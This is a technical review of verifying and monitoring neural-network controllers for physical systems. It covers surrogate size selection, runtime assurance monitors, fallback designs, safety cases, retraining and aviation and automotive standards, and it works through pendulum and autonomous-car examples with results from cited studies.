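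They conclude that robustness grows with the number of parameters. (The paper's introduction says "inversely proportional", apparently by mistake, since the data show the opposite.) The evidence for a general rule is thin, because there are only two plants, with one small network for each, and the formulas differ from the networks in form as well as size. For example, the published formula divides by the cosine of the angle, so its command can become extreme when the pendulum is horizontal. The large networks also have bad runs. On the cart, the large network's score is usually positive, but it scored -396,075 in one run with the time step halved.

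Persistent solutions are a particular problem for a fallback controller. A safety proof can succeed for a pendulum that swings forever within its limits, but the large controller may never regain control if it has to wait until the pendulum is nearly upright. Engineers can rule this out by also proving that the surrogate brings the plant to the region where it hands back control. For the pole, the three-step reachability proof already establishes this.

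The study also shows that fidelity to the large network and control performance can diverge. A pendulum formula trained only to imitate the large network scored -1,061 on average. After tuning for the task, the formulas scored -165 and -207, but the tuning did not constrain their commands to stay close to the large network's.

### Easier verification without worse control

Engineers can sometimes make a surrogate much easier to verify without losing performance. In *Cocktail*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) start with two existing controllers for a plant and train a network to mix their commands, with weights that depend on the state. The mixture performs well, but current tools can't verify it, so they distill it into a single student network.

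They trained two students for each plant. The plain student only imitates the mixture. For the robust student, training randomly alternates between ordinary states and states shifted in the direction that increases the imitation error most. The student must give the original command for the shifted state too, which discourages sharp changes in its output. A penalty on large weights has a similar effect. The table shows the share of 500 random starting states from which the plant stayed safe in simulation, the energy used, and the Lipschitz constant L.

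| Plant and controller | Safe starts | Energy | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator, mixture | 98.0% | 96.3 | not computed |
| Oscillator, plain student | 98.4% | 94.6 | 20.5 |
| Oscillator, robust student | 98.8% | 86.2 | 7.6 |
| Three-variable system, mixture | 98.2% | 12.7 | not computed |
| Three-variable system, plain student | 97.6% | 12.3 | 12.1 |
| Three-variable system, robust student | 99.0% | 11.8 | 7.1 |
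| Pole on a cart, mixture | 99.0% | 28.8 | not computed |
| Pole on a cart, plain student | 99.0% | 29.0 | 126.1 |
| Pole on a cart, robust student | 98.6% | 27.7 | 72.5 |

The differences in safe starts are too small to mean much. On the cart, for instance, 98.6 and 99.0 percent differ by only two starts, 493 against 495. The robust oscillator student's share of safe starts is about as high as any controller could achieve. In 1.25 percent of the starting region, the oscillator leaves the safe set at the first step whatever the command, so no controller can average more than 98.75 percent.

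Computing an invariant set for the oscillator took about 32 minutes with the robust student and about 11 hours with the plain one. For the three-variable system, the tool verified 15 control steps within minutes with the robust student, but crashed with a memory error after 12 steps with the plain one. Wang and colleagues attribute both results to the robust student's lower Lipschitz constant. Fan and colleagues found the same effect with ReachNN.

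The robust student is also less affected by wrong measurements. When an attacker shifted the oscillator's measured state by 10 to 15 percent of its range, the plain student's energy use rose from 94.6 to 837.3 and the robust student's from 86.2 to 132.1.

The safe percentages come from simulation, and the paper doesn't give the students' sizes, so it doesn't show how far a network can shrink before control performance drops.

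### Why neuron counts mislead

The activation function can matter as much as the number of neurons. In *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues timed POLAR on standard plants with different controllers. The table gives the times in seconds for four of the plants. The small networks have two layers of 20 neurons and the large ones have three layers of 100, but the networks for Tora, a cart with a rotating weight, each have one more layer.

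| Plant (state variables) | Small tanh | Large tanh | Small ReLU | Large ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 (2) | 17 | 125 | 3 | not finished |
| Benchmark 3 (2) | 18 | 91 | 8 | 14 |
| Benchmark 4 (3) | 5 | 27 | 2 | 5 |
| Tora (4) | 45 | not finished | 30 | 53 |

A larger network doesn't always take longer to verify. On benchmark 4, POLAR took no longer on a ReLU network with 300 neurons than on a tanh network with 40, although on benchmark 1 the large ReLU network was the only one it could not finish. POLAR was also faster on benchmark 4 than on benchmark 1 for every network, even though benchmark 4 has more state variables. But verification can still take too long when the plant has many variables. On a quadrotor with twelve state variables, POLAR completed only two control steps in two hours. Each network was trained separately, so differences in their weights also affect these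 times.

Two networks that behave almost identically can differ in how easy they are to verify. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) compares two controllers for a simple vehicle, one trained with a strong penalty on the volume of the computed reachable sets and the other with a weak penalty. Sampled runs looked nearly the same, but a fast verifier computed much tighter sets for the controller trained with the strong penalty.

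In another of their tests, the smaller controller was harder to verify. A linear rule with eight coefficients steered the vehicle around two obstacles in every sampled run, but its computed reachable sets overlapped an obstacle. The computed sets for a network with 64 neurons stayed clear of the obstacles for all 24 steps.

*Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) reports a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of 250, 500 or 1,000 neurons. Both verification methods tested did best on the 500-neuron network. Larger networks therefore aren't always harder to verify, and engineers who test only one small and one large surrogate may miss the best one.

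### A procedure for choosing the size

There is no reliable formula for the right size, so engineers have to try several. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) studies networks that imitate model predictive control, a method that solves an optimisation problem at every step to find the best command. A theorem in the paper gives a network size that is guaranteed to be sufficient but is larger than necessary. A smaller trained network, with three layers of 8 neurons (177 parameters), passed the same accuracy check and inherited the closed-loop guarantee.

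For a surrogate, the search could go like this:

1. Fix the property to prove, the tool, the computer and a time limit. Engineers must repeat the proof after every change to the surrogate, so a limit of one night is more practical than one of a month.
2. Choose a range of sizes, starting with a linear rule and going up to perhaps two layers of 64 neurons. Train several surrogates of each size from different random weights, all on the same states and with the same target for the Lipschitz constant.
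3. Measure each surrogate alone, from every kind of state in which it might take over. Include long runs and a changed simulator, and record the worst runs as well as the average.
4. Measure the largest discrepancy from the large controller and compare it with the discrepancy that the surrogate's proof tolerates.
5. Run the proof, and record the time and the size of the invariant set. A proof that covers half the required states isn't a cheaper version of the full proof.
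6. Run the complete system with the intended monitor. Include hard pushes as well as routine operation, and count the takeovers.
7. Plot the four quantities against size. Discard every surrogate without a complete proof, then choose the smallest one for which the whole system performs nearly as well as the best.

Designers should set the acceptable loss in the last step before anyone sees the plots. Suppose a system recovers from a push in 1.1 seconds with an 8-neuron surrogate and in 1.0 seconds with a 64-neuron surrogate. Whether that difference matters depends on the plant.

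Engineers can save time by using the results from sizes they have already tested to choose the next one. Chen, Song and colleagues do this in *Controller-aware Perception Neural Network Pruning for CPS Safety Optimization* to decide how many parameters to remove from a network that estimates distances from camera images. They test a few settings, then score each pair of neighbouring settings, giving a weight of 0.7 to the change in safety between the two and 0.3 to the gap between them. They run the next test about halfway between the two settings in the highest-scoring pair, which puts most of the tests where safety changes quickly.

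Finding a suitable setting took 841 seconds with the fitted curves, about 2,700 with a binary search, and 124,800 by trying every setting. Building the curves for ten pruning methods had taken about 5,600 seconds, so the approach saves time mainly when engineers search more than once. It also relies on the assumption that safety only gets worse as more parameters are removed. Verification time doesn't always increase with a surrogate's size, so engineers should plot it without forcing the curve to rise.

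If no size passes, a lower Lipschitz target, a different activation function or a smaller set of starting states may help more than another change in size.

### When another design is better

The simplest alternative is to do without the large controller. Chaudhury and colleagues compute the reachable sets during training and adjust the network so that the sets reach the goal, avoid obstacles and stay small. For a quadrotor model with six state variables, this produced a network with 96 neurons whose computed sets avoided both obstacles for 20 steps. In a vehicle test, they added a training term that encourages the sets to settle, and the set at step 23 fell inside the set at step 22, which makes the step 22 set invariant. Training only encourages these properties, so the finished network still needs a separate proof. This approach works only if a small network that uses physical measurements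 performs well enough. If one does, this is the best choice, because designers don't have to bound a discrepancy between two controllers or design a takeover.

Tian and colleagues also train the controller that will be deployed, but build it from linear rules. They divide the state space into boxes, and a neural network learns one linear rule for each box. After training, they keep only the rules, so the size of the network doesn't affect verification. On the four plants in the earlier table, their tool verified the controllers in 1.4 to 3.6 seconds, whatever the size of the training network. It verified 15 control steps for the twelve-variable quadrotor in 1,054 seconds. The controllers earned about as much reward as ordinary networks.

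The pole on a cart needed 16 boxes and the quadrotor needed one, so the quadrotor's controller is a single linear rule for each command. When so few rules are enough, deploying them directly is better than monitoring a network. But the number of boxes could grow quickly on a plant that needs finer divisions in several variables, and the commands can jump at the borders between boxes. The advantage in verification speed may also have shrunk since the study, because CORA verified a quadrotor benchmark with a conventional three-layer network in 33 seconds in the 2026 competition.

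For a plant with linear equations, it is hard to do better than a separately designed fallback. Xiong and Jagannathan (2021), in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, generate ten linear-quadratic regulators, which are linear controllers that keep both the deviation from a target state and the control effort small. They find a verified schedule for switching between the regulators and use the result as a shield for a neural controller, which is also active during training. The shielded controller never left the safe set during training, whereas an unshielded one left it on every benchmark, including 1,437 times on the pendulum.

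The shielded controller earned more reward than the linear controllers alone on every benchmark listed, and more than an unshielded network on 19 of 24. Verification took about a second for the pendulum, 70 seconds for a plant with 224 state variables and about 50 minutes for one with 896. The largest plants are many copies of one helicopter model side by side, which are probably easier to verify than a single plant with 896 interacting variables. The proofs cover 500 or 1,000 steps and assume the noise is bounded.

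Xiong and Jagannathan also argue against copying. A neural controller trained for speed or comfort may behave in ways that no simple safe controller can imitate, so a search for a faithful and safe copy can fail. They tested the program-synthesis tool from *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* on 20 plants, and it found no verified controller within an hour on 13 of them. Their own tool also uses a different method of proof, so the result doesn't show that copying caused the failures. Still, it is easier to find a fallback that only has to be safe than one that must also resemble another controller.

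Pruning makes most sense when a large network has to stay in use on limited hardware. Chen and colleagues choose among pruned versions by the greatest width of the vehicle's computed reachable set. For a small self-driving car, ten pruning methods each left about 49 million parameters. One gave a width of 8.5, another gave 490, and the rest gave between 11,455 and 258,083. The choice of what to remove matters more here than the amount. Because the calculation uses the network's measured average error rather than a proven bound on the error, the reachable sets can rank the pruned networks but cannot guarantee that any of them is safe. A pruned controller is also well suited to differential verification.

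The last alternative is a safety filter, which changes dangerous commands without using a second controller, so it never rejects a command just for differing from a surrogate's. It uses a *control barrier function*, a function of the state that determines which commands keep the plant inside an invariant set. The filter passes these commands unchanged and replaces any other with the nearest permitted one.

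The barrier function can itself be a neural network, which engineers then have to verify. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) divides the state space into regions and bounds the network in each one, using small regions only where the function or its safety condition is close to zero. This method was faster than one based on a general-purpose logic solver and handled much larger networks. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* also lists barrier functions among the certificates that α,β-CROWN can check, and notes that some older methods work only for polynomials or fairly shallow networks.

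A filter is a good choice when the large controller is nearly always right and small corrections are enough. But a correction that is barely large enough can leave the plant in a poor position, as the command of +0.64 did for the pole at x = 1.05. If the large controller crashes, the filter has no command to correct, so the system still needs a fallback.

A surrogate is most justified when the large controller already exists and engineers can't replace it, the plant is nonlinear and can't be stopped safely, and nobody has a simple controller that can continue the task. None of these studies compares its method with a monitored surrogate on the same plant, so engineers have to make that comparison themselves. The easiest way is to include a conventional linear controller in the sweep and test it with the same monitor. If the whole system works just as well with the linear controller, there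 is no reason to distill a surrogate. This is true of the pole, whose surrogate is a linear rule that an engineer could have designed by hand.

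## Testing, updating and approving the whole system

The person who approves the finished system receives a proof about the surrogate, a monitor, a takeover design and many test results. A *safety case* combines these into an argument that the system meets its safety requirement, with evidence for every step. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a new skyscraper. Engineers argue from its design that it will stand, rather than testing whether it falls down, and the building deserves as much confidence as their argument does.

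### The claims and their evidence

The table lists the claims that a monitored system with a surrogate needs, and a typical gap in the evidence for each.

| Claim | Evidence | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate keeps the plant safe from every state in which it may take over | Closed-loop proof, with the ranges and disturbances it covers | The proof covers fewer states than the monitor assumes |
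| The monitor accepts only commands from which the surrogate can still recover | Derivation of the acceptance rule, and a proof or thorough test of the monitor's code | The rule ignores sensor error or delay |
| A takeover happens in time | Worst-case timing on the real chip under full load | Average times only |
| The model covers the real plant | Measurements across the whole safe set | Measurements from routine operation only |
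| The large controller can't reach the motor except through the monitor | Design documents and fault injection | A maintenance mode that skips the monitor |
| The large controller stays close to the surrogate (only if the argument uses a discrepancy bound) | A proved bound, or a statistical one with its sampling method | A 95 percent bound that someone reads as covering every state |

The system can be unsafe even when each piece of evidence is correct, if the pieces are based on different numbers. The pole surrogate's proof allows gusts of up to 0.1. If the monitor's programmer assumed gusts of up to 0.05, the limit in the next-state check would be 1.95 instead of 1.9, and an accepted command could take the pole to 2.05. An assessor should therefore begin by comparing the safe set, disturbances, sensor errors, delays and software versions used for each piece of evidence.

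Operating logs are poor evidence that the model is accurate. Suppose the pole's tilt grows by a factor of 1.25 per step instead of the modeled 1.2. Within 0.1 of upright, this changes the next state by at most 0.005, which is hard to see among gusts of up to 0.1. At the edge of the safe set, it changes the next state by 0.1, as much as the worst gust. To check the factor, engineers have to tip the pole far over, with something in place to catch it, and compare the measured motion with the prediction.

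### Why operating hours mislead

If a system fails in a fraction p of independent trials, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 - p)ⁿ, which is about e^(-np) for small p. This probability falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. After n trials without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 trials, that limit is about one in 1,000.

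Showing that a failure rate is low takes a very large number of trials. By this rule, self-driving cars must drive 300 million miles without a death to show that they cause fewer than one death per 100 million miles. Jackson and colleagues quote 275 million miles, which corresponds to a slightly higher human death rate, and compare this with the 20 million miles that the company Waymo claimed at the time. They add that any change to the code invalidates the count.

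The rule also requires the trials to be independent and to resemble the situations that matter. Suppose the large pole controller runs without a monitor for ten years and issues 50 commands a second. Almost all of its roughly 16 billion commands would be issued within 0.1 of upright, so they would repeat essentially the same test. Counting each command as a separate trial would put the failure rate below one in five billion commands, a bound that such repetitive tests can't justify.

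Only a hard push can bring the pole near the fault at 1.0. Suppose someone bumps it once a year and leaves it at a random tilt in the safe set. Each bump has a 2.5 percent chance of landing in the faulty band, so there is a 78 percent chance that all ten bumps miss it. The ten years contain only ten relevant trials, and if none ends in a fall, they show only that fewer than about 26 percent of bumps do. (The 3/n rule, which is rough for so few trials, gives 30 percent.) Simulating 120 random starting tilts takes less than a second and has a 95 percent chance of revealing the fault.

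### The tests that remain

The surrogate's proof already covers every starting state in the model, so tests of the assembled system should look for mistakes in the code, the hardware and the assumptions. If the plant leaves the safe set during a test that meets all the proof's conditions, some claim in the safety case is false. Engineers have to find out which one, rather than record the test as one failure in 10,000.

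*Fault injection* means causing faults on purpose. It is necessary because a good large controller rarely issues commands that the monitor should reject. Engineers replace the controller's commands with bad ones and record what the motor receives. They check the motor because a wiring or software error can let a command reach it even when the monitor correctly rejects that command. Commands close to the limit are the most informative. At x = 1.05, the next-state check should accept +0.63 and reject +0.65.

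The tests should also include late commands, repeated old commands, a crash of the large network, a stuck sensor and the easily overlooked case of a command that isn't a number. A neural network can output such a value after an arithmetic overflow, and in most programming languages any comparison of it with a limit comes out false. A monitor that rejects commands when the predicted tilt is above 1.9 would therefore accept it, whereas one that accepts commands only when the tilt is at most 1.9 would not.

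Tests need to sample rare starting states deliberately, as training did. Useful ones include states at the edge of the safe set, tilts at which control switches between controllers, and counterexamples from failed proofs. Engineers should also combine events, such as by pushing the pole a second time during a takeover or crashing the large network at a tilt of 1.9.

Alarm rates, by contrast, have to be measured in realistic operation, with pushes about as frequent as in service. Engineers can run the monitor without letting it intervene and count how often it would have done so. This count can be wrong once the monitor is allowed to take over, because a takeover leads the plant to states it would not otherwise have visited, such as the pole's faulty band after a false alarm.

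### When a better controller makes the monitor worse

Testing the controller and the monitor separately and multiplying the results can give the wrong accident rate, because the monitor's miss rate depends on which dangerous situations the controller causes. Suppose the controller causes a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one in 100 of the dangerous situations in its own test. Multiplying gives one accident in 100,000 hours, but the real rate could be higher if the controller causes situations that the monitor is more likely to miss. A new controller can also change the miss rate, so an update requires measuring both rates again.

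Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this reasoning on a simulated car in city traffic. A neural network drove the car, and they saved five versions of the network as training progressed. The monitor, which used a laser scanner and conventional software to brake before a collision, stayed the same throughout.

Each version drove in 2,400 scenarios, covering every combination of 150 trips, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The researchers first let it drive without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed the same actions with the monitor on, but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. The monitor's *coverage* is the share of crashes it prevented. The table compares crashes per kilometre for the second and fifth versions.

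| Traffic | Version 2 alone | Version 5 alone | Coverage, version 2 | Coverage, version 5 | Version 2 with monitor | Version 5 with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 | 0.29 | 76% | 57% | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.32 | 73% | 54% | 0.130 | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 75% | 60% | 0.173 | 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 74% | 60% | 0.192 | 0.220 |

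Without the monitor, version 5 crashed less often than version 2 at every traffic level, but with the monitor on, it crashed more often. The extra training had mostly removed crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, and the remaining ones were harder to prevent. An assessor who combined version 5's crash rate without the monitor and the monitor's coverage measured on version 2 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the traffic levels, but the actual rate was 0.174.

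Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can happen and make no claim about how common it is. Their car was far from a finished product, since it crashed every few kilometres. The difference in normal traffic is small enough to be due to chance. The test also left out the harm that false alarms can do, because the monitor could not brake until a crash was close. The monitor raised false alarms in 0.4 to 1 percent of the simulation steps, which at ten steps a second averages one every 10 to 25 seconds.

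### When a guarantee survives a new controller

The car's monitor missed between a quarter and almost half of the crashes, so its value depended on which crashes the controller caused. A monitor that never accepts an unsafe command doesn't have this problem. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) works out the conditions under which a safety guarantee depends only on the monitor, so that engineers can replace the controller without repeating the safety argument. The paper is a draft, marked version 0.5, and contains proofs but no experiments.

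The guarantee survives under three conditions:

- At every step, the monitor determines a set of acceptable commands, and the entire set is free of commands that could endanger the plant or prevent the fallback controller from recovering.
- The motor carries out a command only if it is in this set. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over, and the large controller has no other route to the motor.
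- Engineers have shown in advance that the accepted commands and the fallback controller keep the plant safe, whichever large controller is running.

The probability that the plant ever becomes unsafe is then at most the probability that the set contains a dangerous command, summed over all steps, plus the probability that the advance argument fails. This bound doesn't depend on the large controller, so it still holds if someone swaps the controller mid-run, even if the new one deliberately looks for the monitor's mistakes.

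The first condition rules out the common shortcut of testing each proposed command separately and accepting a small error rate. Suppose the test accepts 5 percent of dangerous commands, and the controller proposes another command after each rejection. If the errors are independent and all the proposals are dangerous, there is a 40 percent chance that the test accepts one of the first 10 and a 92 percent chance that it accepts one of the first 50. This can happen even if the controller isn't malicious, because many planning programs try again after a rejection.

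The pole's next-state check meets the first condition when the tilt measurement is exact. At any tilt x, it accepts commands from -1.9 - 1.2x to 1.9 - 1.2x, all of which keep the pole within the range covered by the surrogate's proof. If the measurement gives only a range of possible tilts, the monitor should accept only commands that are safe for every tilt in that range. It can then accept an unsafe command only if the true tilt is outside the measured range.

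If the chance of such a mistake is one in a million per step, and there are 50 steps a second, the upper bound on the total risk reaches 18 percent after an hour. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend estimates whose stated error probability covers the whole run. They also warn against combining separate ranges for each variable. If 13 variables each have a range that is right 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all 13 ranges are right only 51 percent of the time.

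The third condition is the hardest to meet in practice, because the plant model has to hold for every sequence of accepted commands. For example, a retrained controller might reverse the pole's motor at full power many times a second. Each command could pass the check, but the motor might overheat and weaken, an effect the pole's equations don't include. Engineers can address this by limiting how quickly commands may change, provided the surrogate's commands also stay within that limit.

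### What to redo after retraining

How much work a new large controller causes depends on why the system trusts its commands.

| Basis for trusting a command | Still valid with a new large controller | To redo |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy bound without a monitor | The surrogate's proof | The bound, before the new controller runs |
| Fixed or moving threshold from the surrogate's proof | The safety argument | Alarm rates and timing |
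| Threshold from sampled discrepancies | The surrogate's proof | The samples, the threshold, alarm rates and timing |
| Next-state check | The safety argument | Alarm rates and timing |
| Monitor that misses some dangers | The monitor's benefit is unknown until new tests | Tests of the whole system |

Suppose retraining changes the large pole controller's rule from -1.2x to -1.3x. It is still a good controller and brings the pole within 0.3 of upright in one step. However, false alarms now begin at a tilt of 1.5 instead of 1.8 with the fixed threshold, and at 1.73 instead of 1.9 with the moving threshold. The next-state check still raises no false alarms. The pole stays safe under all three monitoring rules, so only its performance after a push has changed.

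Engineers might want to retrain the surrogate as well, so that the two networks match again. This takes much more work, because a new surrogate needs a new closed-loop proof, which may produce a different invariant set and tolerance. The thresholds, takeover tests and conditions for handing back control all depend on these. Keeping the old surrogate and changing to a next-state check is usually easier.

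A safety case that records which evidence supports each claim makes such decisions easier. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes this kind of record, so that an update reopens only the claims it affects. The paper also notes that a change in operating conditions can invalidate a threshold that engineers set by testing, even if the software hasn't changed.

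### When a simple monitor can't meet every demand

Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car can't have all three of the properties it needs. It should be *verifiable* (simple enough to prove correct), *tolerant* (intervening only when necessary) and *sensitive* (preventing accidents in a wide range of conditions).

The monitor is difficult to design because it has to recognize what is on the road. Suppose it brakes when a certain share of the laser scanner's points are close to the car. If the required share is low, the car will stop for falling snow, but if it is high, the monitor may miss a motorcycle. Software that can tell snow from a motorcycle solves this, but it may be too complicated to verify.

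The problem does not arise with the pole because its sensor measures the tilt directly, and the next-state check has all three properties. The argument matters for a large controller that steers a car from camera images. If the monitor gets the car's position and the obstacles from another neural network, that network becomes part of the safety case, and a proof about the surrogate does not show that the network is right.

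In Jackson and colleagues' solution, certified control, the large controller does the difficult work of filtering out the snow and selecting laser points to send the monitor as evidence that the road is clear. The scanner digitally signs its measurements, so the controller can choose among them but can't invent any. The monitor checks that every point is at least the stopping distance away and that the points cover the lane without large gaps. If the controller leaves out the points on a real obstacle, a gap remains and the monitor rejects the evidence.

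They tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The monitor accepted the controller's evidence in the confetti test and rejected it when they made the controller ignore the cables. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller, and they proved it correct by hand. It can still miss thin obstacles and can't tell a paper bag from a rock. The method also requires the controller to produce evidence for its decisions, which a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands does not do.

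Sometimes the measurements don't contain the information the monitor needs, and better software can't fix that. Suppose the pole's sensor measures how far the pole has tipped but not in which direction. At a tilt of 1.9, a command of -1 keeps the pole safe, but at -1.9 the same command pushes it over. The monitor gets the same reading in both cases, so if it accepts the command 95 percent of the time when the command is safe, it also does so 95 percent of the time when the command is unsafe. Wan and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. The only remedies are another sensor, a proof that one of the two situations can't occur, or a fallback controller that works in both.

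### What standards and regulators ask

The closest match to a monitored surrogate is F3269-21, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), written mainly for drones. ASTM lists it as active, and JSA's contents list shows this edition in the 2026 volume of ASTM standards. The standard describes a safety monitor and a switch that can pass control from an unassured function (here, the large controller) to a recovery function (the fallback controller). It also allows engineers to upgrade the unassured function after certification with minimal changes to the approval.

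A safety assessment sets the level of assurance that the monitor, the switch and the recovery function must meet. Meeting it is harder for a surrogate because it is itself a neural network, and conventional aviation software standards assume that engineers can trace code to written requirements. A closed-loop proof should help, but a linear fallback controller would probably be easier to get approved.

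EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation, and SAE International, an engineering association, are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. They consulted the public on a draft in August and September 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development, and the working group's page at EUROCAE gives a target date of 31 December 2026.

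The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, is also still writing its rules. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA published its first proposal in November 2025 and closed comments in March 2026, but had not responded to them as of September. The proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. In June 2026, EASA extended its separate concept paper to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation that may operate with nobody present. A large controller that flies without a pilot's supervision would probably count as advanced automation, so its developers should discuss the evidence with EASA early.

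The main document on the safety of AI in road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI and functional safety across industries, but as a technical report it offers guidance and sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been preparing a specification, TS 22440, to follow it, so an assessor should check which of the two is current. Fink and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800 and TR 5469 recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. They also say that a safety engineer should derive the requirement from a risk analysis, a control engineer should turn it into limits on the plant, and a specialist should translate those limits into a property that a tool can check.

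The process industry has less guidance. Its functional safety standard, IEC 61511, covers the systems that shut down a plant in an emergency, and Fink and colleagues noted in 2025 that it did not address neural networks for this purpose. An engineer using a surrogate in a cooling tower would therefore do best to keep a conventional shutdown system for the 60 °C limit. The monitor and the surrogate can then reduce how often the shutdown system has to act, but the approval of that system doesn't depend on them.
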